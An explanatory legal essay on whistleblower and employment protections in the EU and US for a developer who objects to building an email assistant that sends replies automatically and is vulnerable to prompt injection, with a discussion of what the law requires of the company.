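The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive gives employees fairly strong protection if they report breaches of the law in areas such as product safety, data protection and network security. Employers may not retaliate against an employee who had reasonable grounds to believe her report was true, and she may go directly to the authorities. If her employer then dismisses her, it must prove that it had another reason. The AI Act extends this protection to breaches of its own rules. The directive probably also covers breaches of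 the Cyber Resilience Act, because the EU has added that act to its list of product laws.

She has less protection if she merely thinks a lawful product is unwise, so it will matter to her whether susceptibility to prompt injection counts as a vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act.

In the United States, whether employees are protected when they report a problem depends on the state and the subject of the report. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, so it could apply if a company told investors that an agent was secure while knowing otherwise. California protects employees who report suspected violations of the law to a manager or an authority. Its 2025 law on frontier AI adds protection for some safety staff at the largest developers, but mainly when they report dangers that could kill or seriously injure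 more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than a leaked mailbox would cause.

A professional code may help an employee who refuses to do the work, but not reliably. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), a doctor objected to testing a medicine for infants because it contained a large amount of saccharin. New Jersey's highest court accepted that a code of ethics can sometimes make a dismissal unlawful, but it ruled against her because her code did not clearly forbid the research and respectable doctors could disagree about the risk. A developer who objects to building an email assistant could easily lose for the same reason.

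### What she could tell her manager

The Cyber Resilience Act might not apply to a company that builds an assistant to answer its own mail unattended, since the act covers products supplied to others. The GDPR would still apply in Europe because the mailbox contains other people's personal data. In the United States, the company could face a negligence claim or FTC action, but probably only after something had gone wrong.

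The law does not forbid every assistant that is vulnerable to prompt injection. But the developer could tell him that a notice on the contact page would not make up for inadequate security, and that the company would have to justify the powers it gave the assistant. If a version that drafted replies for staff to check would do nearly the same work, he would find it hard to explain to a judge why he had chosen one that sent them automatically.
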